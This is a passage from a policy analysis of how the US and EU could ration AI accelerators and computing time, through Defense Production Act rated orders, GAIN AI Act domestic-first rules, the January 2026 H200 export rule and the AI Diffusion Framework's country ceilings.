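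For a modest order this gap may matter little. A billion-dollar order would be about 1 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre sales in the quarter to July 2026. NVIDIA is in California and must accept a rated order for its products, and it can fill the order from chips that TSMC and others are already making for NVIDIA's other customers. The agency in the worked example got its GPUs without any factory changing its schedule. The gap matters when the government wants something that isn't already being made, such as a custom chip or more GPUs in total. A rating cannot make SK Hynix produce more memory, or make TSMC package NVIDIA's chips before Apple's or AMD's.

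The Pentagon has extended its reach a little through security-of-supply arrangements, in which two defence ministries agree to help each other get priority from their countries' companies. The 2024 update added nine partners to the regulation's list, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. South Korea is the most useful of these for AI chips because of its memory makers. But the arrangements are not legally binding, and a partner's companies give priority voluntarily. They also serve defence needs, so a civilian agency buying GPUs for hospitals could not rely on them. Taiwan, which has the most serious bottlenecks in chipmaking and packaging, is not on the list.

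An ally's defence ministry can also ask for American priority support, and Commerce can authorise a foreign government to place a rated order with an American supplier. The Act also covers help for critical infrastructure abroad, so a friendly government whose power grid was under cyberattack could, in principle, get GPUs ahead of an American cloud company. Washington would have to decide that the order served American national defence, so the ally would depend on American goodwill and have no right to priority.

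### Rating computing time instead of chips

Because the Act covers services as well as goods, an agency could place a rated order for time on GPUs already running in American data centres. This would not depend on factories in Asia, and it would be quicker than ordering new chips because the operator only has to move other customers' work off the machines. The government can also return the time when the emergency ends.

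The regulation lets a company refuse a rated order for something it produces or acquires only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or the share of production it sold in that period, whichever is greater. An AI company that keeps all its computing time for its own models might therefore be able to refuse. A cloud company that rents out half its GPUs could not refuse outright, but it could probably protect much of the half it keeps. This would be an odd result in an emergency, since the rules would most affect the machines that outsiders already use.

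A contractor needs specific permission to use its rating to buy production equipment or items for enlarging its plant. A cloud company with a rated contract for computing time would therefore probably have to ask Commerce or the agency behind the contract before using the rating to order 50,000 new GPUs for its data centre.

### Dividing the whole supply

Rating an order moves one buyer up the queue. Under the Act's separate allocation power, the government can decide how companies divide a good among many buyers and uses. For instance, officials could make a chipmaker reserve part of its monthly output for future rated orders, or cap the amount that goes to a particular use. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to hold back exports of masks and surgical gloves.

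Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

An agency could probably rate a GPU order without these findings, but the White House would need them to ration GPUs across the economy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System* puts the findings in a section on controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, and no president makes a finding about scarcity before each of the Pentagon's 400,000 ratings. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents the findings as conditions for using Title I at all, which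 is probably too broad.

A government could easily make the first finding about accelerators in 2026, but would struggle to make the second. Defence orders are small compared with NVIDIA's sales, so a few ratings would meet most military needs with little disruption to other buyers. The compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe is different, because a government that took most of the world's leading chips would be controlling their distribution in any ordinary sense.

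### Whether anyone has rated a GPU order

No rated order for data-centre GPUs is publicly known, but this is limited evidence that none has been placed. Ratings are a standard part of defence contracts, so the Pentagon has very likely bought some GPUs under a DO rating, inside a radar or a military server. The records that companies must give the government are confidential by default, and GAO found that agencies themselves had difficulty tracking their rated contracts during the Covid pandemic.

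An order that took thousands of GPUs from commercial customers would be harder to hide, because those customers would complain. The government has also needed such an order less than one might expect during a shortage. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced two machines for the Energy Department, one with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and one with 10,000. The department arranged them through partnerships with companies, and Oracle agreed to provide computing time immediately. A buyer that large, with land, electricity and political influence to offer, can often negotiate a good place in the queue.

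Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, proposed going further and using the Act to set up a public alternative to the private cloud companies, which would add competition and support research. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, which gave officials information about who was using chips but did not change who received them.

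### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the renewals have become short. The powers were due to expire on 30 September 2025, then on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap spending bill, extended them to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that President Trump signed it on 2 September.

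Trump then used the Act in October to support oil refining. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million. The money came from Title III of the Act, which pays companies to expand production but doesn't give any orders priority. But Title III and Title I expire on the same date, so the administration was evidently treating both as still in force.

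Title I will lapse on 11 December without another extension. The armed forces could still put their own orders first under an older law, the Selective Service Act of 1948. Civilian agencies would lose more, and they are the most likely to want GPUs for a hospital system or a power grid.

A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, to September 2031, but restrict Title I. The president could use Title I only to deal with a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

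Under those limits, an official could not rate a GPU order merely because a research programme was running late. It is less clear how much they would restrain a determined president, who could declare a national emergency over AI on their own authority. Dozens of national emergencies are in force at any time. The limits might do more to disrupt routine military buying than to restrain a president, since most of the Pentagon's rated contracts are not tied to a particular emergency. Congress would have to decide how to treat those contracts.

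The same bill would let the Act's fund carry over up to $2 billion in unspent money each year, up from $750 million. The bill would narrow the government's power to give orders but expand its power to pay subsidies, the part of the Act that Grabow objects to most.

### Europe's version

The European Union wrote a similar power into its Chips Act of 2023, with much tighter conditions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first declare a semiconductor crisis on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission can then issue priority-rated orders for chips that critical sectors such as health, energy, transport or defence need. The supplier gets a fair and reasonable price and is protected from claims by displaced customers. It can ask for a review if it cannot fill the order or if doing so would be an unreasonable burden. A supplier that refuses can face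 a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day, which for a large company is far heavier than the American fine.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| When officials can use it | At any time, for an approved programme | Only after the Council declares a crisis |
| Who can place or issue orders | Several agencies, and companies they authorise | The Commission |
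| Who must accept | Any supplier located in the country | Mainly chip factories with special status under the Act, or with public support on that condition |
| Use so far | Hundreds of thousands of orders a year | None by the end of 2025 |

For AI, the narrow list of suppliers limits the European power more than the crisis requirement does. The power applies to factories, and no factory in Europe makes leading accelerators or high-bandwidth memory. It does not cover NVIDIA, which designs chips, or a cloud company renting out GPUs in Frankfurt. An American agency can order from the company that sells the chips, but the Commission could declare a crisis and still have no factory that makes the right products.

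The Council also did not declare a crisis in autumn 2025, when a dispute between the Netherlands and China over the chipmaker Nexperia left European carmakers short of simple chips. The Commission had begun consulting on a revision of the Chips Act that September. Activating the Act's crisis powers faster would help with a shortage like that one, but for accelerators a revision would also have to cover sellers and cloud operators, or secure supply from abroad by contract.

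### Steering supply without a formal order

China's government can intervene in chip manufacturing because the factory is in China, whereas American ratings cannot reach that part of the supply chain. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had begun intervening in how Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, divided its output. They were giving priority to Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI accelerators, according to the report. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which limits how many advanced chips it can make. Giving Huawei more of that output leaves less for other Chinese chip designers.

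This allocates factory capacity, and it affects chip supply much earlier than a rated order to NVIDIA would. It may also be faster, since nobody has to approve a programme, write a rating or wait 15 days for an answer. But the displaced companies have no published criteria to consult and no obvious way to appeal. The account rests on anonymous sources, so it is better evidence that officials intervened than of how much output they redirected.

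The White House has also used informal pressure over access to a model. Anthropic initially limited Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations. In April 2026, two months before the government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, the White House objected to a plan to give more organisations access. It was concerned about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve them all. Anthropic denied that compute was a constraint.

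If Anthropic was right about capacity, only the security concern remains. Even if the White House was right, keeping other customers out was a crude way to protect the government's access. A rated order for a set amount of service would have put the government's work first and let Anthropic sell the remaining capacity. It would also have required officials to name an approved programme and work out how much service they needed, which an informal objection did not.

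## Domestic-first rules: serving home customers before foreign ones

A domestic-first rule puts every home customer ahead of certain foreign ones, whereas a rated order moves one named buyer up the queue. Under a domestic-first rule, the government doesn't have to buy anything, and the seller still chooses among its home customers.

The best-known American proposal is the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren offered it in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress never enacted it, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a related test for sales of older NVIDIA chips to China.

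### What an exporter would have to certify

The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, opens with a claim that Americans wait many months for chips while chipmakers sell the same chips to embargoed countries and their close partners. To sell to those countries, an exporter would have to attach a certificate to its licence application, and Commerce would have to refuse any application without one.

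Part of the certificate covers a right of first refusal for Americans. Once the exporter decides to sell abroad, it must notify Americans of the price and quantity and give them at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms. It must then fill their requests before supplying the foreign buyer.

The exporter must also certify that it has no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one. The export must not foreseeably cause such a backlog or reduce production capacity for Americans, and the exporter cannot give foreign buyers better prices or terms. The backlog test is much harder to satisfy than the right of first refusal, because one unfilled American request for a comparable chip could block the whole export. The right of first refusal covers only the chips in the proposed sale.

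The amendment covers a chip if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2. It also covers any chip that exchanges data with its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. Without the memory test, the amendment would not cover NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for China. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly misses both processing tests, but its memory runs at about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

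### Which foreign buyers would come after Americans

The amendment would require a licence for sales to most of the world, but it exempts three groups of countries in the export regulations, which include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and most of NATO. A chipmaker selling to a German company would need no new licence and therefore no certificate. Sales to the Philippines, a treaty ally outside those groups, would need a licence but ordinarily no certificate. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described the rule more broadly, reporting that Americans would come ahead of buyers in all other countries, including allies.

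The definition of a "country of concern" creates the uncertain cases, because it covers any country that the Director of National Intelligence believes is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed state. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported American suspicions that China was building a military facility at a port in the United Arab Emirates, which has since become a major buyer of AI chips. An intelligence assessment could therefore have put a friendly government's orders behind American ones.

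Banks and Warren dropped that definition in November 2025, when they and four other senators introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill instead uses published lists of countries under American arms embargoes and other strict controls, and adds Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries, including China. Only buyers tied to those countries would need a new licence, so allied companies would not be affected.

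However, the November bill's rules also depend on who owns the buyer, even when the buyer is abroad. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would have to wait behind American customers, while a Malaysian company's data centre there would not. The September amendment's rules depended only on where the chips were going, so it would have treated the two alike.

The November bill also leaves out chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The September thresholds would have covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. In the House, John Moolenaar offered his own amendment in September and a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), at the end of October. The bill is close to the Senate's November version.

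Both later bills would forbid officials from choosing among American buyers. They would also let "trusted" American cloud companies send chips to their own data centres in most foreign countries without the licences that existing rules require. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, pass annual audits and limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10 percent.

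### From the Senate vote to the Commerce rule

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included a version of the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. The House had no matching provision. The Senate's bill stalled in the House, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists it as held at the desk from 12 November. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of a compromise bill, which President Trump signed on 18 December.

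By then Trump had announced he would allow H200 sales to China. Commerce set the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials previously presumed they would refuse such exports, but they now review applications case by case if the chip, like the H200, has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

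The rule requires exporters to show that American supply is sufficient. An exporter must certify, with supporting data, that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Bureau promises to check these certificates routinely.

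The rule also caps the processing power that can go to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received of the same chip since its launch. Chinese and Macau buyers can therefore get at most one of every three chips sold to them and American customers combined. Because the count starts at launch, an older chip that has already sold in large numbers in the United States starts with a high cap.

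The rule gives Americans no right of first refusal, so an exporter need not advertise its chips to them before selling to China. But it must have an independent laboratory in the United States test samples from every shipment. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still presume they will refuse chips sent to China directly from other countries, so a chip made in Taiwan must enter the United States first. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of such chips unless they help build up the American technology supply chain. Together, the rule and the duty work much like a tax on sales to China.

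*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Washington was still licensing H200 sales to China case by case in early December 2026. Few of the chips have been shipped, and NVIDIA's licensed sales in the quarter to July came to less than $890 million. The supply test may have held back some sales, but Chinese officials have also pressed companies to buy domestic chips, so the low figure is poor evidence of how strict the test is.

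### One thousand chips under each rule

Suppose a chipmaker has made 1,000 chips of a new model. It fills its American orders first and wants to sell the rest to a Chinese company. No American customer asks for the remaining chips during the notice period, and the chipmaker expects no shortage in the coming year.

| American orders | Chinese order | Exports under the November bill | Exports under the January rule |
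|---|---|---|---|
| 700, all filled | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 600, all filled | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| 700 filled, and 50 overdue for a comparable chip | 300 | 0 | 300 |

If the chipmaker delivers 700 chips at home, the January rule's ceiling is 350, so the exporter can sign either certificate and ship all 300. If the chipmaker delivers only 600 at home, the ceiling falls to 300, and it has to sell the other 100 chips elsewhere, perhaps to Japan, even though no American buyer wants them.

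In the last case, 50 American orders are overdue for a comparable chip made on the same production line. The November bill bars the export because a backlog exists, whether or not the Chinese sale caused it. The January rule depends on whether the export would cause a delay, and shipping the 300 chips delays nobody because they are already finished. If the factory still had to make them, the exporter probably couldn't sign that certificate either.

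Both tests depend on what counts as a normal wait. If customers usually receive chips within three months, an order that takes nine months is late. After a year of shortage, nine months may be normal, and the same order would no longer count against the exporter. Unless officials set the standard in advance, the tests become easier to pass as Americans wait longer.

The right of first refusal has a different weakness: companies can request chips without having to buy them. In the first case, suppose three American cloud companies each request all 300 remaining chips as a precaution. American demand would then appear to be 1,600 chips instead of the actual 700. Under the November bill, each company has 15 business days to make its request and another 15 to take "material steps" towards buying. A company could therefore delay the sale for about six weeks while it watches rental prices, then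 decide not to buy. A pending request may also count towards the backlog if it states a quantity, price and delivery date, which could block other exports.

The November bill partly deals with this problem by requiring Commerce to write rules for letting a sale go ahead when an American request was not made in good faith or not completed on time. The September amendment has no such safeguard. Requiring a deposit would be simpler than judging good faith. At $30,000 a chip, a 10 percent deposit on 300 chips would be $900,000. It would count toward the price, and a speculator who didn't complete the purchase would lose it.

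### What the 2026 defence bill contains

In 2026 supporters of tighter controls shifted their focus from giving Americans first refusal on chips to restricting sales to China directly. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the defence bill includes three chip-export bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The GAIN AI Act is not among them. As of 9 December, the final votes had not taken place, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

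The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), one of the three bills, also comes from Banks and Warren. As introduced in April, it keeps a form of the domestic-first idea but makes the government responsible for the certificate. At least 30 days before approving a licence for China, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not harm Americans' supply of advanced chips or major components such as high-bandwidth memory. The January rule names only factory capacity, although its ban on delays would also apply to those caused by memory.

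The April bill would bar chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more outright, with no right of first refusal and no ceiling tied to American sales. It would set much lower thresholds for chips that came to market after 1 January 2026, so NVIDIA could not design a new model just under the main limit. It would also cancel existing licences and suspend new ones until the administration had given Congress a strategy for competing in AI.

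If the defence bill keeps those provisions, the January rule's case-by-case sales will stop, at least temporarily. The negotiators have evidently changed some of the April text, because Faisal describes a ban on NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months, while the April bill's ban has no end date. Neither he nor AIAIAI.FYI reports what happened to the certificate about American supply. A ban would free chips for other buyers without requiring anyone to measure domestic demand, but it would also block sales of chips that no American buyer wanted.

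### Who wanted the GAIN AI Act, and who did not

The most active public supporter was Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, MacKenzie presented the bill as a response to the administration's looser controls on H20 sales and possible sales of Blackwell chips. The group wants to shorten waits for American companies and slow China's AI industry. It helps to consider these aims separately, because a rule could slow China's industry while doing very little for an American start-up.

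Microsoft also supported the bill, and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff it did too. Both companies buy enormous numbers of GPUs and would have been first in line for any chips the bill diverted from China. The exemption for trusted companies would also have spared them licences for many of their foreign data centres. These commercial advantages make their support weak evidence that smaller buyers would have benefited.

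NVIDIA replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. It compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration's abandoned plan to limit chip exports country by country. The Semiconductor Industry Association and authors at CSIS also opposed the bill. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the bill would undermine its strategy of flooding global markets with American technology and conflict with recent chip deals with China.

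Brookings likewise argues that the bill would damage the global market for American chips. A foreign company can't plan a data centre around an order that an American buyer may take over at the last minute, so it has a reason to look for another supplier. This objection is strongest against the September amendment, which requires licences for much of the world and defines "country of concern" loosely. It is weaker against the November bill, which leaves nearly all foreign customers outside China unaffected. The main dispute over that bill is whether selling to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American chips or helps them compete.

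The White House's own policy also weakens its objection. Four months after Sacks lobbied against the bill, Commerce required exporters to prove that sales to China would not delay American orders. The administration may have objected more to Congress writing domestic priority into law than to the priority itself, since Commerce can change its own rule whenever a trade deal requires it.

### Whether sales to China displaced American buyers

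In 2025 both sides drew on a remark by Jensen Huang. According to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, he appeared to confirm on an earnings call that everything was sold out and AI start-ups were scrambling for capacity. NVIDIA later said that cloud companies had rented out the H100s and H200s they already owned, but that it could still fill new orders for those models.

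A start-up that rents GPUs by the hour can face a shortage even while NVIDIA has chips in stock. A right to buy chips would help it only if it also had the money and somewhere to install them. The bill's preamble mentions small businesses, start-ups and universities, but its right of first refusal belongs to all Americans equally. Officials would have been forbidden to choose among them, so NVIDIA could have sold every diverted chip to Microsoft.

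Sales to China were also too small at the time to explain the queue. In the quarter to October 2025, when the Senate voted, NVIDIA sold about $50 million of H20s, compared with total data-centre revenue of about $51 billion. Even if every H20 had displaced an American order, this would have affected about 0.1 percent of data-centre sales.

The shortage of new chips was much clearer by 2026, but licensed sales to China were still less than 1 percent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. If the company can deliver 170 units next year against demand for 200, diverting 1 percent of that supply from China would cover 1.7 units of the 30-unit shortfall.

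Supporters can reasonably answer that export controls and Chinese policy kept sales small. If sales grew, the Institute for Progress estimate implies that making a million H200s for China could delay up to 750,000 B200s, which American customers would notice. Displacement is therefore a credible risk, even though the evidence that it had already happened on any important scale is weak.

NVIDIA's statements make enforcement hard to judge. In August 2026 its finance chief told investors that supply would keep limiting growth. In the quarter that had just ended, the company had shipped H200s to China under licences that depend on certifying no delay to American orders. The supply warning and the certification could both be accurate if those H200s came from stock, or if Commerce accepted long waits as normal. Outsiders can't check without NVIDIA's order book, which the company does not publish.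 The November bill would have made the conflict harder to avoid, because it would have required exporters to use their disclosures to investors when predicting a backlog.

Most foreign demand comes from outside China, and none of these rules puts buyers in Europe, Japan or South Korea behind Americans. To noticeably shorten the wait for American buyers, a domestic-first rule would have to cover those buyers too, which would mean taking chips from allies that Washington wants to keep using American technology.

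## Country quotas and export licences

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule capping the AI computing power that most foreign countries, including many friendly ones, could import. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is still the fullest attempt to divide chips among countries. BIS never enforced it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

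Export controls extend further than rated orders because they cover chips made in Taiwan if the makers use American technology. The US government can therefore block shipments of finished GPUs to a particular country, even though it can't make TSMC package them.

### Three tiers and a ceiling

The Framework required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, but made exceptions by country. Commentators soon called the resulting groups of countries "tiers".

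The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: ten members of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing time to train a leading model. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia. Officials would by default refuse licences to export chips to them.

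Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Yemen, was in the middle tier. Each had a total ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its ceiling, and refuse them after that. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its ceiling raised by up to 100 percent. No country had qualified by July 2025, when the list in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was still empty.

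Two kinds of purchase did not count towards the ceiling. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A data-centre company that met strict security conditions could also apply to become a "national validated end user". If approved, it received its own allowance in each country where it operated, rising to 5,064 million TPP in 2027, more than six times the country's ceiling.

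### Converting the ceiling into chips

NVIDIA's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the basic ceiling was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the same figure. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and the later GB300 has about 60,000, so a country could import far fewer of these chips.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
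|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Country ceiling, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| Country ceiling with full assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 43,900 | 26,300 |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,500 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

With each generation of chips, these limits allow fewer chips but the same total processing performance (TPP). For example, 13,200 GB300s have the same combined TPP as 50,000 H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the limits as shrinking, which is true only of the number of chips. Middle-tier countries do, however, fall behind countries without a ceiling. The OpenAI campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation. Even if they were only GB300s, a middle-tier country's three-year ceiling would be less than 1 percent of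 the campus's total.

The TPP formula penalises some newer chips, however, because it counts only a chip's highest score at any precision. The GB300's score of 60,000 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. In 8-bit arithmetic it is only slightly faster than a B200. A country that trained models in 8-bit arithmetic would therefore get about a third less computing power under its ceiling if it bought GB300s instead of B200s.

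### What a trusted company could place abroad

Cloud companies based in the top tier could apply for a broader status, "universal validated end user", which let them build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each one. In return, they could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

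An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries but only 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance. It could place 70,000 in Malaysia, even though Malaysia's own ceiling is 50,000, because its chips would not count towards that ceiling. A neocloud with 50,000 H100s could place only 3,500 there.

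These percentages made little difference to the industry as a whole. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters in the top tier. But the percentages mattered a great deal to Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7 percent limit.

The country ceiling therefore applied mainly to buyers that the US government had not vetted. Under the Framework, Malaysia could have hosted hundreds of thousands of GPUs, as long as American companies or validated local ones owned them.

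### What the Framework was for, and who objected

BIS said it wanted to keep chips and the most advanced models away from China and other adversaries, and to keep the largest training clusters in countries where theft and smuggling were less likely. It also wanted other countries to benefit from AI, and American companies to stay ahead. The White House described the last aim as having the world's AI run "on American rails".

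These purposes did not include sharing out scarce chips, and the ceiling did not reserve any. A Polish company with a licence would still have had to join NVIDIA's queue. In a shortage, though, chips that a middle-tier buyer was not allowed to buy would have gone to someone else, most likely an American cloud company. The Framework would therefore have worked in part as a rule that put American buyers first, and it would have applied to allies as well as China.

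Many of those allies objected. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission complained on the day of the announcement that the rule restricted access for the others. Poland and the Baltic states, among Washington's most loyal supporters in Europe, were in the same group as countries that had no alliance with the United States. CSIS suggests Washington wanted partners that could police re-exports as strictly as it did, which not every dependable ally could promise.

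The uniform ceiling was also hard to defend as a way of sharing chips. It allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 27 in Estonia. As in Weitzman's model, equal rations work badly when needs differ this much.

Malaysia had the most to lose from the Framework. CSIS reports projections that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half designed for NVIDIA's most advanced accelerators. At the 2.8 kilowatts per GPU planned in Ohio, that half would power roughly 600,000 GPUs. Some of this demand came from China. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts, and the Framework's supporters would have considered the loss of that business a success.

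CSIS expected the longer-term damage to be political. Middle-tier countries might accept being behind in AI, but they would resent an American rule designed to keep them there, and some might cooperate to build a modest AI industry that did not depend on Washington. The Framework also controlled the most advanced closed models but exempted those published openly, which gave middle-tier countries a reason to favour open models, many of which come from China. These are predictions about a rule that never operated, though the resentment was real. Some countries would have gained. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the Framework would have given them a published ceiling and let them place small orders without a licence.

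Industry objected to the rule's worldwide scope. NVIDIA said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) argued that export controls should apply to a list of dangerous countries, as they had for decades, and complained that the administration was rushing out more than 200 pages of rules days before a new president took office. Both companies stood to lose sales, although NVIDIA would lose little in a year like 2026, when it can sell every chip it gets.

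### How the Framework ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Framework and would rescind and replace it. The Commerce Department called the Framework's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and Kharon, a company that researches trade restrictions, reported that the department also cited burdensome requirements. The administration also objected, as the allies had, that the rule gave dozens of friendly countries second-class status.

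The Framework remained in the regulations for another eighteen months because a press release can't repeal a regulation. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Law firms such as Pillsbury said clients had to weigh the risks of ignoring an unenforced regulation. The older controls continued throughout. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reported that BIS had to remind exporters that month that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence wherever they were.

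### The worldwide licence that lasted two weeks

Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March that Commerce had drafted a rule requiring American permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators. The draft had no exempt tier of allies, and in that respect it was broader than Biden's Framework. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) had correctly predicted that the concerns behind the Framework would also motivate Trump's officials.

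The draft US rules would place more requirements on larger purchases, according to Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide*. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a fairly simple review. Buyers building larger clusters would need advance clearance and might have to disclose their business models or admit American inspectors. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, the host government would have to make security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI. The draft did not define how much investment would count as matching.

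The draft would have applied the simple review to orders of up to 60 million TPP, more than twice the Framework's limit for small orders. Its top threshold of 12 billion TPP was about 15 times the Framework's country ceiling. TrendForce noted that Nscale, a British neocloud, was planning to supply Microsoft with GPUs totalling about that much computing power, but across four sites in the United States and Europe. The draft would have been looser than the Framework for Malaysian buyers but stricter for British and Japanese buyers, who would have needed permission for the first time.

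Commerce sent a replacement rule for review within the government on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) said the discussions had been preliminary.

### What governs exports in December 2026

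The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about Chinese companies renting chips abroad but also formally repeals the Framework. Exporters no longer need a licence for every destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores the earlier licence requirements for certain groups of countries, including China and the Gulf states. It also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling through them too high. In those five countries, sales to companies with American headquarters or parents need no licence if the exporter reports them.

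To illustrate the change, suppose a company that will not serve Chinese customers wants to buy 20,000 GB300s, which total 1,200 million TPP.

| Buyer and location | Under the Framework | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence, but a certificate | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Above the basic ceiling | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Above the basic ceiling | Licence needed |
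| American cloud company in Malaysia | Allowed if trusted and within the 7 percent limit | No licence, but the exporter reports the sale |

Under the Framework, the Polish and Malaysian companies could still have bought the chips if they had been validated or if their governments had given assurances. The March 2026 draft would have required all four buyers to get clearance in advance.

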